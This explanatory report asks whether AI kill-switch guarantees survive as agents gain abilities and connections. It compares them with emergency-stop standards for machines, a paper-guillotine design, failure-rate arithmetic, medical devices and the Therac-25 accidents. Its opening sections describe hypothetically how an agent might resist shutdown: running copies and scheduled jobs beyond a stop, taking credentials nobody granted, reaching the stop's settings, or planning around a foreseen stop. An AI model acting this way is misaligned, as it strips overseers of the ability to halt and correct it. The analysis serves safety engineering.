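# Whether shutdown and kill-switch guarantees survive as AI systems gain abilities and connections

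## What a guaranteed stop is and what it depends on

An emergency stop halts a machine to prevent or reduce a hazard, and one person can trigger it with a single action. On a factory robot, it is a red button. The robot stands in a marked area, one controller drives its motors, and anyone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the gripper can hit the button without asking permission or knowing how the robot works. The arm stops, the motors lose power, and nothing moves again until someone deliberately resets the button.

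Now suppose an office uses an AI agent, which is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer. The agent handles supplier invoices from a rented account in a cloud provider's data centre. It reads mail, sends payment orders and updates the company's database. It has started four copies of itself to clear the month-end backlog, and it has scheduled a job for two o'clock every night. One afternoon an accountant notices money going to the wrong firm and closes the chat window. This doesn't stop the copies or the nightly job, and the bank already has the afternoon's payment orders.

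People use the name "kill switch" for any means of halting an AI system quickly, whether it acts on software, a network, hardware or the power supply. The name suggests a single device, like a red button. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that a factory has "one big switch", while for AI the idea is "more of an aspiration than a reality". The factory switch also has a stop guarantee, which is a justified claim that the stop will work with a stated reliability under stated conditions. AI systems gain abilities and connections after release, and the question is how much of such a guarantee remains afterward.

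### Four things that "stop" can mean

The international standard for emergency stops on machines, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires the stop function to be available at all times and to override everything else the machine is doing. The stop must stay in effect until a person resets it, and the reset alone must not start the machine. Designers must also build it so that the person pressing the button doesn't have to think about what the stop will do. This last rule makes the designer wholly responsible for making the stop harmless, which is why a bystander can use it.

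An ordinary stop ends work when nothing has gone wrong. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the end of a shift as the typical example, when the robot should halt without dropping what it is holding. A proper ordinary stop also keeps staff from using the red emergency stop button as an off switch.

A sensor triggers a protective stop, for example when a person steps through a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening. According to the *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, the arm then holds still with its motors powered and monitored, and it may resume by itself or wait for a manual reset. The draft vocabulary in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) adds that the robot keeps its place in the program so that it can restart easily. IBF Solutions reports that the new robot standards set a higher default reliability for this stop than for the emergency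 stop. This makes sense because the protective stop guards people every day, whereas ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards and forbids designers to use it in their place.

Permanent shutdown is the only stop that takes a system out of service for good. A robot halted with the red button may be back at work within the hour, while scrapping the arm shuts it down permanently. A language model is a file that is easy to copy, so shutting it down permanently means that nobody can start any copy again. That is a much stronger claim than saying that one running copy has been halted. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide is "an almost impossible thing to do". People who disagree about whether an AI kill switch is feasible are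 often talking about different kinds of stop.

### What a guarantee adds to the button

A stop guarantee covers what happens after somebody presses the stop button. It must specify the hazard, the safe state, the maximum time, the failure rate and the system it covers.

The hazard comes first because a stop protects only against dangers that stopping removes. Stopping a robot arm keeps it from crushing a hand, but the hot weld it has just made can still burn someone. ISO's standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

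The safe state is the condition in which the stopped system no longer causes the hazard. For a robot arm, this usually means standing still with the power off. But some machines grip a workpiece with a magnet, and cutting its current could send the piece flying. ISO therefore notes that such holding equipment may have to keep running through an emergency stop.

A safety engineer needs to know the maximum time a machine takes to stop. If a robot arm takes half a second, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 centimetres in that time, so a light curtain closer than that to the arm won't protect them, even if it works perfectly. Universal Robots lets customers set limits on both the stopping time and the distance the arm travels while stopping.

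No stop works every time, so the guarantee also includes a limit on how often the stop may fail. TÜV Rheinland, an outside body, certifies Universal Robots' safety functions at performance level d, the second-highest grade for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. Two separate channels check each other, so a single fault cannot disable the stop.

Last, the guarantee covers one defined system. The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics*, distinguishes the robot (arm and controller) from the robot system, which adds a gripper or welding gun with its equipment, and from the robot application, which adds the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. Universal Robots certifies only the robot. Whoever fits a tool to the arm and installs it is responsible for the complete machine, because an arm with a blade is more dangerous than the same arm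 with a soft gripper, even if both stop equally fast.

The office could try to write the same five entries for its invoice agent. The hazard is money sent to the wrong firm. In the safe state, no new payment orders go out, and the bank has a list of the doubtful orders already sent. The maximum time has to be shorter than the bank takes to make a payment final. For the failure rate, the office would need many trials of the stop, or a calculation from the reliability of its parts. The defined system would be a list of the specific model version, software version and accounts, which would be easy to write on the first day but hard to keep accurate.

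### The parts of an AI agent

The model is the part people usually mean by "the AI". It takes text in and puts text out. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that on its own, a model has no memory from one call to the next and cannot carry out actions. When a model "pays an invoice", it outputs a payment request as text in an agreed format.

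The harness is the conventional software that acts on the request. It runs the model with the information it needs, carries out the model's request, and runs the model again with the result. It also determines when this loop ends, so an agent's ordinary stop is part of the harness. A tool is anything the harness can operate at the model's request, such as a web browser, a mail account or a shell (a program that carries out typed commands on a computer). A credential is a password or digital key that lets the harness use an account or service. An agent may also call a sub-agent, which is another agent with its own model that can use tools and call further sub-agents.

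Perez (2026) concludes in *The Law of Stop* that text in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until the program around the model executes it. That program is ordinary software, so somebody can halt it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. In practice, though, "the program" is several programs, often controlled by different companies, so there are many places where somebody can halt part of an agent but perhaps no single place where somebody can halt all of it.

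*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform. The environment is what the agent acts on, such as files, databases and websites. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel through which people get the agent. The accountant who closed the chat window affected only the platform. Liu also finds that builders of harnesses increasingly make sessions resumable, so that an interrupted job can pick up where it left off. This is sensible for long tasks, but it means that ending the running program may not end the task.

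### Five conditions

A stop guarantee holds, for a robot or for an agent, only while five conditions hold together.

The stop must reach everything hazardous. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires the stops on a robot cell to halt all robot motion and every other hazardous function, including those at the border with neighbouring areas. Machine designers use the term "span of control" for the part of the machinery that a given button stops. Under ISO rules, the span is the whole machine unless there is good reason to make it smaller. An agent's span is harder to define. It must include copies, sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and Perez adds the instructions that the agent has already sent, which somebody must close one by one.

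The stop path must be independent of the system it stops. The path is everything a stop command passes through, from the person or sensor, through the signal and the logic, to the final cut-off. If it runs through the system itself, one fault can both cause the danger and disable the stop. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, defines a simple example, the limiting device on a robot. It halts all motion and is "independent of the control program and the application programs", so a programmer's mistake cannot switch it off. A typed request for an agent to stop has no such independence, because it works only if the model's next output complies. Revoking the agent's key at the bank is much better, provided that the agent has no administrator's rights over the keys.

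The system must also end in a safe state, which halting alone doesn't ensure. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and an abrupt halt can release them, so operators shut it down in a set order. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy allocation and has deprived the desalination plants of power. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and the water supply takes days to return. The invoice agent has a small version of the same problem if it halts after marking a bill as paid but before sending the money.

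The system must not work against the stop. Machine designers have seldom had to consider this, because a train resists its brakes only by momentum, which an engineer can calculate in advance. But software that selects actions to reach a goal may select one that blocks or delays the stop. Shutdown resistance is the usual term for any behaviour by which a system prevents, delays or ignores an authorised instruction to stop, whether the cause is a misread instruction, a deliberate plan or something else. It does not require a wish to survive. Corrigibility is the opposite disposition, to accept correction and shutdown from those entitled to order them. This condition and independence can partly substitute for each other. A cut-off that the agent cannot touch works even if the agent resists, and a weak cut-off is less alarming if the agent is fully corrigible, though ordinary faults can still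 disable the cut-off.

Someone or something must trigger the stop in time. The red button relies on a bystander seeing or hearing the danger, but Perez describes scenarios in which nobody is in a position to trigger a stop. In one, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. In another, a connected oven overheats when the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. In a third, an office assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps, so no single moment calls for a stop. Nitzberg pointed out to Hall that even an alert overseer may have to act before the facts are known. While the overseer hesitates, the system keeps running, even if every other condition is met.

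### Two kinds of growth

Capability growth is an increase in what a system can do with the access it already has, through better planning, new skills or a new version of the model. Connectivity growth is an increase in what the system can reach, such as tools, credentials, networks or other agents. If the invoice agent gets a new model but keeps the same accounts, its capability has changed. Its connectivity changes when it gets a key to the payroll system, even if its model stays the same.

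The distinction between capability and connectivity is not always clear. Liu argues that capability belongs to the model and harness together, so better memory in the harness makes the agent more capable even if the model stays the same. A shell adds to both capability and connectivity, because it lets the agent run programs it has written and gives it access to the computer. An agent can also gain connectivity that no one granted it, once it is capable enough to find a password in an old file and use it.

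Connectivity growth bears hardest on reach and independence, and capability growth on resistance and timing, but each can threaten all five conditions.

| Condition | How capability growth can threaten it | How connectivity growth can threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| The stop reaches everything hazardous | The agent can run more copies and scheduled jobs within the same account | Effects spread to accounts and agents outside the old span of control |
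| The stop path is independent | The agent can find a way from its own tools to the settings of the stop | The stop and the agent come to share a network, an account or an administrator's key |
| The end state is safe | Longer and more complex jobs leave more work half done at any moment | Other systems come to depend on the agent, and halting it disrupts them |
| The system does not work against the stop | The agent can foresee a stop and plan around it | Resistance that had no effect before now has the means, including other agents that could restart it |
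| Someone or something triggers the stop in time | The agent acts faster and makes fewer of the clumsy errors that alert an overseer | Harm appears in places that nobody responsible for the stop is watching |

Robots also gain abilities and connections, such as when a factory fits a new gripper or links two robot cells. That work takes a mechanic, a purchase order and usually a day without production, so the factory has an obvious occasion to recheck the stop. An AI agent can gain abilities or connections in a minute. If a supplier replaces the model overnight, or a manager clicks "allow" when the agent requests access to the calendar, the office is relying on a stop that somebody tested on a different system.

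## How an emergency stop on a machine is specified and proved

Before a factory can rely on an emergency stop, the machine's manufacturer has to decide what the stop must do, build it and prove that it works. A paper-cutting guillotine is a good example because its operator reaches under the blade all day. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), written for IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, follows one from the first list of hazards to the finished control system. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025) updates the example to the current standards.

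The operator pushes a stack of paper under the knife by hand. A clamping bar comes down hard to hold the stack, and then the knife cuts through it. Hydraulic pressure drives both the bar and the knife.

### Guards before buttons

Designers begin by listing the hazards as if the machine had no protection. On the guillotine, the clamping bar can break bones, the falling knife can amputate, and even the stationary knife can injure a hand. The list has to cover normal cutting, cleaning, repairs, knife changes and foreseeable misuse, such as an operator disabling a guard.

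ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk, sets the order in which designers reduce risk. According to ISO, they first make the machine itself safer, then add safeguards and complementary measures, and use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. The standard is under revision, and IBF Solutions reports that a third draft appeared in August 2026 after the first two failed to win approval.

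The guillotine's designers can guard against the stationary knife without any control system by linking it to the clamping bar, so that the bar covers the blade whenever both are at the top. They can also cover every opening except the one the operator uses. But they can't make the knife weaker, because it would no longer cut, and they can't fence off the operator's side, because the paper goes in there.

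Safety functions have to deal with the rest. A safety function is a task of the control system whose failure would immediately increase the risk. One function on the guillotine requires the operator to hold down two buttons, one with each hand, while the bar and knife are coming down. Another uses a light curtain to interrupt the cut if a second person reaches in.

Under Hauke and colleagues' specification of the two-button function, the bar and knife must stop coming down when the operator releases either button, and springs must return them to the top, even if the power fails. The machine has 250 milliseconds to respond. A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second covers 40 centimetres in that time, so the buttons must be at least that far from the blade. If the control system detects a fault in itself, the knife stays at the top until somebody has repaired the fault and acknowledged it. To start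 another cut, the operator must release both buttons and press them again together.

The emergency stop comes after all this, and ISO 12100 classes it as a complementary measure only. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a guide from a German sensor manufacturer, says it ranks low because a person has to trigger it. The guillotine's knife falls too fast for anyone to notice a hand beneath it, decide to act and press the emergency stop in time. The two-button control needs no such decision, because an operator who moves a hand towards the blade has already released a button.

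### The rules for the red button

Under ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, the red button overrides everything else in every operating mode, whether the guillotine is partway through an automatic series of cuts or in the middle of a knife change. But the stop must not impair other protection, such as fire suppression or a mechanism that frees trapped people. On the guillotine, the springs provide that release, so an emergency stop doesn't leave a hand pinned under the bar.

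When someone presses the button, a mechanical catch holds it down (engineers call this latching), and the stop lasts until somebody resets it by hand. ISO made both the catch and the manual reset compulsory in the 2006 edition. Without them, a worker at one control panel could restart a machine while the colleague who had stopped it was reaching inside. The instructions must tell users to inspect the machine before they reset it, and after the reset, restarting takes a separate command. ISO still does not count the emergency stop as protection against an unexpected start, so a mechanic who works inside the machine needs another safeguard, such as a locked power switch.

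An emergency stop button's span of control is the part of the machinery it stops. On a guillotine, that is the whole machine. Designers may divide a long production line into several spans if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production for no benefit. They have to consider what a person at each button can see, hear or smell, and they have to mark which part the button stops. Leuze complains that the standard doesn't clearly define what this marking should look like. On packaging machines, nobody should have to walk more than five metres to reach a button.

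IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Stop category | What happens to the motion | What happens to the power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine coasts or brakes mechanically to a halt | The power goes off at once |
| 1 | The drive brakes the machine in a controlled way | The power goes off once the machine is still |
| 2 | The drive brakes the machine in a controlled way | The power stays on |

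An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1, depending on the risk assessment. A heavy roller that would coast for half a minute without power is safer with category 1, because the motor can brake it. The guillotine suits category 0, since its springs lift the knife when the power is cut.

A category 2 stop leaves the motor with enough power to move. Only its electronics hold the machine still, and a fault in them could restart it when the person who pressed the button may be freeing a colleague. Category 2 suits short interruptions after which production should resume quickly, such as a robot arm's protective stop.

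Cutting a machine's power does not always stop its motion. Leuze distinguishes an emergency stop, which halts a dangerous movement, from an emergency switch-off, which cuts the flow of energy. If a machine holds a load up with compressed air and has no brake, shutting off the air lets the load fall.

### How reliable the stop has to be

The designers next have to decide how often each safety function may fail. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, offers a method that considers whether the injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long periods, and whether they could avoid it. The guillotine gets the worst rating on all three. The operator reaches into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, the standard's threshold for frequent exposure, and has almost no chance of avoiding the knife.

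The third question, whether people can avoid the danger, is the most open to argument, so the 2023 edition gives more guidance on it. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the accident insurers' association, lists three circumstances that each rule out avoidance: the danger arises too fast, people have no room to move away, or they can't perceive it.

The worse answer to all three questions leads to performance level e, the strictest of five. Each level covers a range of average frequencies for dangerous failures, those that leave the safety function unable to act when needed. A fault that stops the guillotine unnecessarily doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

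| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These are averages over many machines. If a thousand guillotines at the weak end of level e ran continuously, a given safety function would fail dangerously on about one of them each year.

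The standard lets designers lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, and accidents on guillotines are rare. Hauke and colleagues still keep level e. Existing guillotines already have safety functions at that level, so their low accident rate is not evidence that a lower level would be enough.

### How a design reaches its level

The calculation starts with the architecture, which the standard divides into five categories, unrelated to the stop categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, meaning one path from the sensor through the logic to the part that cuts the power. One fault can disable it. Category 1 makes that fault less likely by using well-tried components, and under the 2023 edition, complex components don't qualify as well-tried. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the channel, either when the safety function has to act or at least a hundred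 times as often as it has to act. Category 3 has two channels, so the function survives any single fault. In category 4, it must also survive a build-up of undetected faults.

The designers then estimate how long each channel will run before a dangerous failure, preferably from the component makers' data. They also estimate the diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. If a channel fails dangerously once in a hundred years on average and the coverage is 90%, a failure that the tests miss occurs on average once in a thousand years.

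One common check on an emergency-stop button compares the signals from its two contacts. The contacts change only when somebody presses the button, so the check can detect a fault only then. In DGUV's example of how the current standard can limit the credit for such checks, 99% coverage requires a test at least once a month, and testing less than once a year counts as 0%. A button that nobody has pressed since last year's inspection may therefore get no credit for its built-in check.

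Two channels are also of little use if a single cause, such as dirt, overheating or a short circuit, disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Machine designers address it with a points system that scores measures such as separating the two channels' cables. A design in category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65 points out of 100.

Finally, they add up the failure rates of everything in the stop path. The complete function can be at a lower level than each of its parts. Suppose the sensor, the logic and the hydraulic valves each fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Each part is at level e, but together they fail dangerously 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which puts the complete function at level d.

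The sum depends on which parts the designers include. Hauke and colleagues imagine a large machine with 20 emergency-stop buttons that halt 50 drives. The calculation should include only one button, the logic and the drives that are dangerous at the worst spot, because one person presses one button and only a few drives can hurt anyone at a given spot. Adding up all 70 parts would give a needlessly bad result. Leaving out the other parts is reasonable for a machine whose moving parts stay where the designer put them.

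Leuze gives performance level c as the minimum for the emergency stop itself and adds that a single channel may be enough. On the guillotine, the emergency stop reaches level e with little extra effort, because the control system already has safety functions at that level and the designers connect the button to them with two separate circuits.

The emergency stop should still work when the other safeguards have failed or somebody has defeated them. If it uses the same logic and valves as those safeguards, a fault there can disable everything at once. The two channels make such a fault very unlikely, and frequent use of the shared valves helps to reveal problems early, but the emergency stop on this guillotine is still less independent than it looks to the operator.

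### Breaking the machine on purpose

A calculation can be correct even if the machine is wired wrongly, so the standard also requires validation. Validators check the design on paper and test the finished machine. DGUV stresses that the 2023 edition always requires at least a functional test of each safety function. TÜV Rheinland, the certification company, says the validator should not be the person who designed the control system.

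A functional test shows that the stop works when nothing is broken. The higher architecture categories also set requirements for how the machine behaves after a fault, and validators check these by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. They might disconnect one of the two wires from the emergency-stop button, bridge a contact so that it can't open, or block a valve, and then press the button. In a two-channel design, the machine must still stop. If its diagnostics are supposed to detect that fault, the machine must also stay stopped until somebody repairs the fault.

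Nobody can inject every possible fault, so ISO 13849-2 lists the ones to consider for each technology. The 2023 edition of Part 1 includes the validation procedure that used to be in Part 2, but the fault lists remain in Part 2. A draft of the next Part 2, DIN's *Sicherheit von Maschinen* (2026), covers mechanical, pneumatic, hydraulic and electrical parts, from springs and hoses to cables and microchips. It also lists fault exclusions, which are faults that designers may ignore. Exclusions keep the work manageable, but each one is an assumption, and the current standard doesn't allow a part to reach level e on exclusions alone.

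The manufacturer then puts the drawings, risk assessment, calculations and test results into a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. For most machines, European law does not require a certificate from an outside body. A machine that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements, but only those the standard covers. A table in *STN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the Slovak edition, shows that for emergency stops this standard covers only the specification of the function. The manufacturer needs ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 for the rest.

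### A stop that waits for years

The guillotine's operator uses its two-button control all day, so many faults are soon noticed. A chemical plant's shutdown system may go unused for years. It might consist of a sensor that measures the pressure in a reactor, a controller, and a valve that closes the feed pipe if the pressure gets too high. The valve stays open while the plant runs normally, and it may stick in that position. Hauke and colleagues describe how fine dirt settles in the gaps of a hydraulic valve that seldom moves, and how lubricants make the seals of a pneumatic valve swell. A stuck valve doesn't affect normal operation, so the fault can go unnoticed until the pressure rises and the valve fails to close.

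ISO 13849-1 covers safety functions that have to act more than once a year. For functions used less often, it refers designers to IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, which IEC 61511 adapts to the process industry. Both were under revision in 2025, according to *Funktionale Sicherheit* (2025), the programme of a conference held by the German standards body DKE.

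The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a plant's shutdown system fails when it is needed, such as when the pressure rises. Because the system is idle until then, this measure is more informative than a failure rate per hour. IEC 61508 grades it by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 means a probability between 0.1 and 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4 at between 0.0001 and 0.00001.

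The probability depends on how often staff carry out a proof test, which is a periodic test that reveals hidden faults. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests, and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the probability that the system has failed is practically zero. It then rises steadily and reaches about λ × T just before the next test. A dangerous rise in pressure can come at any moment, so the average is what counts, and the average of a straight line that starts at zero is half its final height:

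average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

If a shutdown system has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044. That is roughly one failure in 230 demands, which is within SIL 2. If the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, the system will fail to stop it about once in 2,300 years.

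Under the formula, the guarantee depends on maintenance. If the owner tests the system only every five years to save money, the same equipment has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.022 and drops to SIL 1.

The test also has to find the faults. Suppose that staff check the electronics but never close the valve completely, and so miss a tenth of all dangerous failures. Those failures build up over the 20-year life of the plant and contribute about 0.0088 to the average probability of failure on demand. The nine tenths that the yearly test finds add 0.0039. The total is nearly 0.013, which is outside SIL 2. Owners have a reason to skip the full test, since closing the valve interrupts production.

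### What a second channel adds

The owner could install a second sensor, controller and valve, so that either set can shut off the feed. If the two channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed would rise with the square of the time since the last test. Its average over the year would be (λ × T)² ÷ 3, or about 0.000026, which is 170 times lower than for a single channel and low enough for SIL 4.

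Real channels have things in common. The same cold night can freeze both sensor lines, and the same technician can set both sensors wrongly. Engineers use β for the share of failures that disable both channels at once. These failures behave as if there were only one channel, so the calculation gets a second term:

((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2

If β is 5%, the first term is 0.000023 and the second is 0.000219. The total is about 0.00024, which is SIL 3. Adding the second channel makes failure 18 times less likely. It would be 170 times less likely without common-cause failures, which account for nine tenths of the remaining risk.

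A third identical channel would lower the total probability of failure only from 0.00024 to 0.00022, because in this simple model whatever disables two channels together also disables the third. Using two different kinds of sensor and valve would help more. If that halved β to 2.5%, the probability would fall to about 0.00013, so two different channels can be safer than three identical ones.

β is also the least well-supported number in the calculation. Engineers can estimate λ from the records of thousands of similar valves, but common-cause failures are rare and depend on the particular plant, so they estimate β largely from checklists and judgement. Since β determines nine tenths of the result, the second decimal place means very little.

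### What the figures assume

All these calculations concern random hardware faults, such as valves sticking or contacts welding. These faults happen at unpredictable moments, but the failure rate over many parts is fairly stable, so engineers can measure it and use it for the next machine.

Mistakes in the design work differently. Hauke and colleagues call them systematic failures and point out that only a change can remove them, for example to the design or the manufacturing process. Software faults account for a large proportion of them. A program doesn't wear out. If it handles a certain combination of signals wrongly, it does so every time and in every copy, so a yearly failure rate can't be derived from the fault. Two channels that run the same program also make the same mistake together.

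The standards set requirements for how safety software is developed. Developers specify what each safety function must do, have the specification reviewed, design and write the program in small parts, and test each part and then the whole program against the specifications. They keep safety software separate from the software that runs production, so that a change to the cutting program can't overwrite a stop signal. For simple tasks, they can use restricted programming languages, in which they mostly connect ready-made, tested blocks. Higher performance levels require stricter measures. DGUV explains that the requirements may drop by one level where two channels run different software, because both are then less likely to contain the same mistake.

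All this gives good reasons for confidence, but it doesn't produce a number like λ. A system certified to SIL 3 has a calculated probability of failure for its hardware and a record of careful work for its software. The method also depends on people specifying in advance what the program should do for each input, which is possible for a controller that closes a valve above a certain pressure but much harder for a language model. TÜV Rheinland notes that designers may use AI in safety-related controls, but that ISO 13849-1 contains no additional requirements for it.

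The figures also apply only to a fixed design. The guillotine's calculation is for particular valves, a particular program and a planned life of about 20 years. Anyone who changes the machine has to check whether the calculation still applies, and a large enough change can require a new conformity assessment. The calculation also leaves out attacks through a network connection.

Finally, the machine must not respond to being stopped. A knife that has stopped a thousand times is no harder to stop the next time, except through wear, which λ already includes. The standard recognises that operators do respond, by bypassing safeguards that slow them down, and its 2023 edition requires designers to reduce the motivation to do so. The guillotine's restart rule is one precaution. The next cut starts only after both buttons have been released and pressed again together, so an operator who tapes one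 down to keep a hand free cannot start another cut. The designers could build in this defence because they knew the trick, but the failure rates do not account for tricks that nobody has thought of.

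## Stopping a medical device when switching off can harm the patient

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe unaided. If a nurse switches it off because of a fault, somebody has to start ventilating the patient by other means within minutes. Stopping a pump that delivers noradrenaline, a drug that maintains blood pressure, poses the same problem. The body removes half of the drug in about two and a half minutes, so only about a sixteenth is left ten minutes after the pump stops. The blood pressure of a patient in shock may collapse well before then.

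The paper-cutting guillotine is safe with the knife at the top and the power off, but a ventilator has no such position. It is safe only while the patient is still getting air, either because the device keeps running in a simpler way or because somebody has taken over.

For some devices, whether stopping is safe depends on when it happens. An insulin pump should stop when the patient's blood sugar is falling too low, but several hours without insulin can endanger the life of a person with type 1 diabetes.

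### What has to keep working

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, distinguishes basic safety from essential performance. Basic safety means the device doesn't cause direct physical harm, such as electric shocks or burns. Essential performance is the clinical work whose loss or deterioration would create an unacceptable risk. A ventilator that is switched off is unlikely to shock or burn the patient, but it no longer provides the breathing support that is its essential performance.

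The essential performance of an intensive care ventilator is to keep ventilation within the alarm limits or raise an alarm. Raising an alarm is acceptable because staff can keep the patient alive by squeezing a bag by hand, so the alarm is useful only if someone who can do this is close enough to hear.

The standard also requires the device to remain safe under a single fault, meaning the failure of any one protective measure or the presence of any one abnormal condition. Designers can meet this requirement by making a protective measure so strong that its failure is negligibly unlikely. They can also add a second measure and show either that the device will detect the first fault before the second measure fails or that the second measure is very unlikely to fail during the device's service life. If one fault causes another, the two count as one, so a designer can't count two protections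 as separate if they depend on the same power supply. Unlike the machine standards, IEC 60601-1 doesn't grade protective functions by failure rate.

Manufacturers use ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to decide which risks are acceptable. They list the hazards, reduce the risks, and have to check whether each protective measure creates a new risk. For example, a ventilator needs protection against excessive pressure, which can injure the lungs, but a cut-off that stayed triggered would suffocate the patient. A better design releases the pressure and then lets the next breath begin.

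The same reasoning leads to different stops for different devices:

| Device | What a stop must end | What must remain |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy machine | The beam | A record of the dose already given |
| Closed-loop drug pump | Automatic changes to the dose | A supply of the drug, an alarm and manual control |
| Surgical robot | Movement, and sometimes power to the instruments | A firm hold on the instruments and a way to take them out |

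### Ending a radiotherapy beam

The radiotherapy machine is the simplest of these, because staff can complete an interrupted treatment later. But a stop button is of little use if nobody notices an overdose. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, points out that people can't see or feel radiation, so a hazard may already have done unacceptable harm by the time anyone finds it.

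IEC 60601-2-1, the safety standard for radiotherapy electron accelerators, requires two dose monitors to measure the beam. The first ends the treatment at the prescribed dose. If it fails, the second ends the treatment slightly above that dose, and a timer provides a further limit. A fault in one monitor must not affect the other.

The standard also distinguishes between interrupting and terminating a treatment. The operator can continue with the same settings after an interruption but has to select all of them again after a termination, which makes it harder to restart out of habit.

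### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated them, so only partial information exists on how the manufacturer developed and checked the software.

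Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the machine, which could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it spread a weak beam with magnets. For X-rays, it fired about a hundred times as much current at a metal target, which turned the beam into X-rays, and a filter then evened them out. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. If the machine fired the strong beam while the target was out of the way, the patient got an enormous dose.

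On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this combination. AECL relied much more on software for the Therac-25 and reused code from earlier models.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction made during that time. The screen showed electron treatment and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray strength. The patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose.

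The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The beam had been so intense that it overwhelmed the dose monitors, which showed only a small fraction of the prescribed dose. The software treated the event as a pause, so the operator could resume by pressing one key. She did, and the machine fired at the patient again. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault caused a fatal overdose in another patient at the hospital.

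The Therac-25 had an automatic stop, but it acted only after the first overdose. Having more than one monitor didn't help because they shared a weakness. Restarting was also far too easy, since the software allowed up to five pauses before it required a full reset. In an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the operator resumed treatment four times because, according to the screen, the patient had received no dose. Operators had learned to expect harmless stops, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days.

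The Therac-20 had the same software fault. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that students who typed unusual sequences into the university's Therac-20 blew its fuses and tripped its circuit breakers. The hardware had masked the fault, so it had looked like only a nuisance. Years of safe use were evidence that the code and hardware were safe together, but AECL carried over only the code to the Therac-25.

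According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL's first safety analysis of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out the software, although the machine's safety depended almost entirely on it. Leveson and Turner found that the analysis did give a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy, with no apparent justification. After an accident in Hamilton, AECL suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and announced that the new one was at least 100,000 times safer. Four more accidents followed. The last, in Yakima, Washington, happened because a software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip its check of the turntable.

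In 1987, AECL announced changes to the Therac-25 that included a hardware circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and halt the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this as an independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It works even if nobody has found the error. Although coding errors contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, they note that most computer-related accidents stem from gaps in the software's requirements, so careful programming alone can't replace such a circuit. But this independence is easy to lose. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them.

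### Falling back to a fixed dose

A physiologic closed-loop controller measures something in the patient's body and automatically adjusts a treatment, such as anaesthesia, oxygen or insulin. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for these devices.

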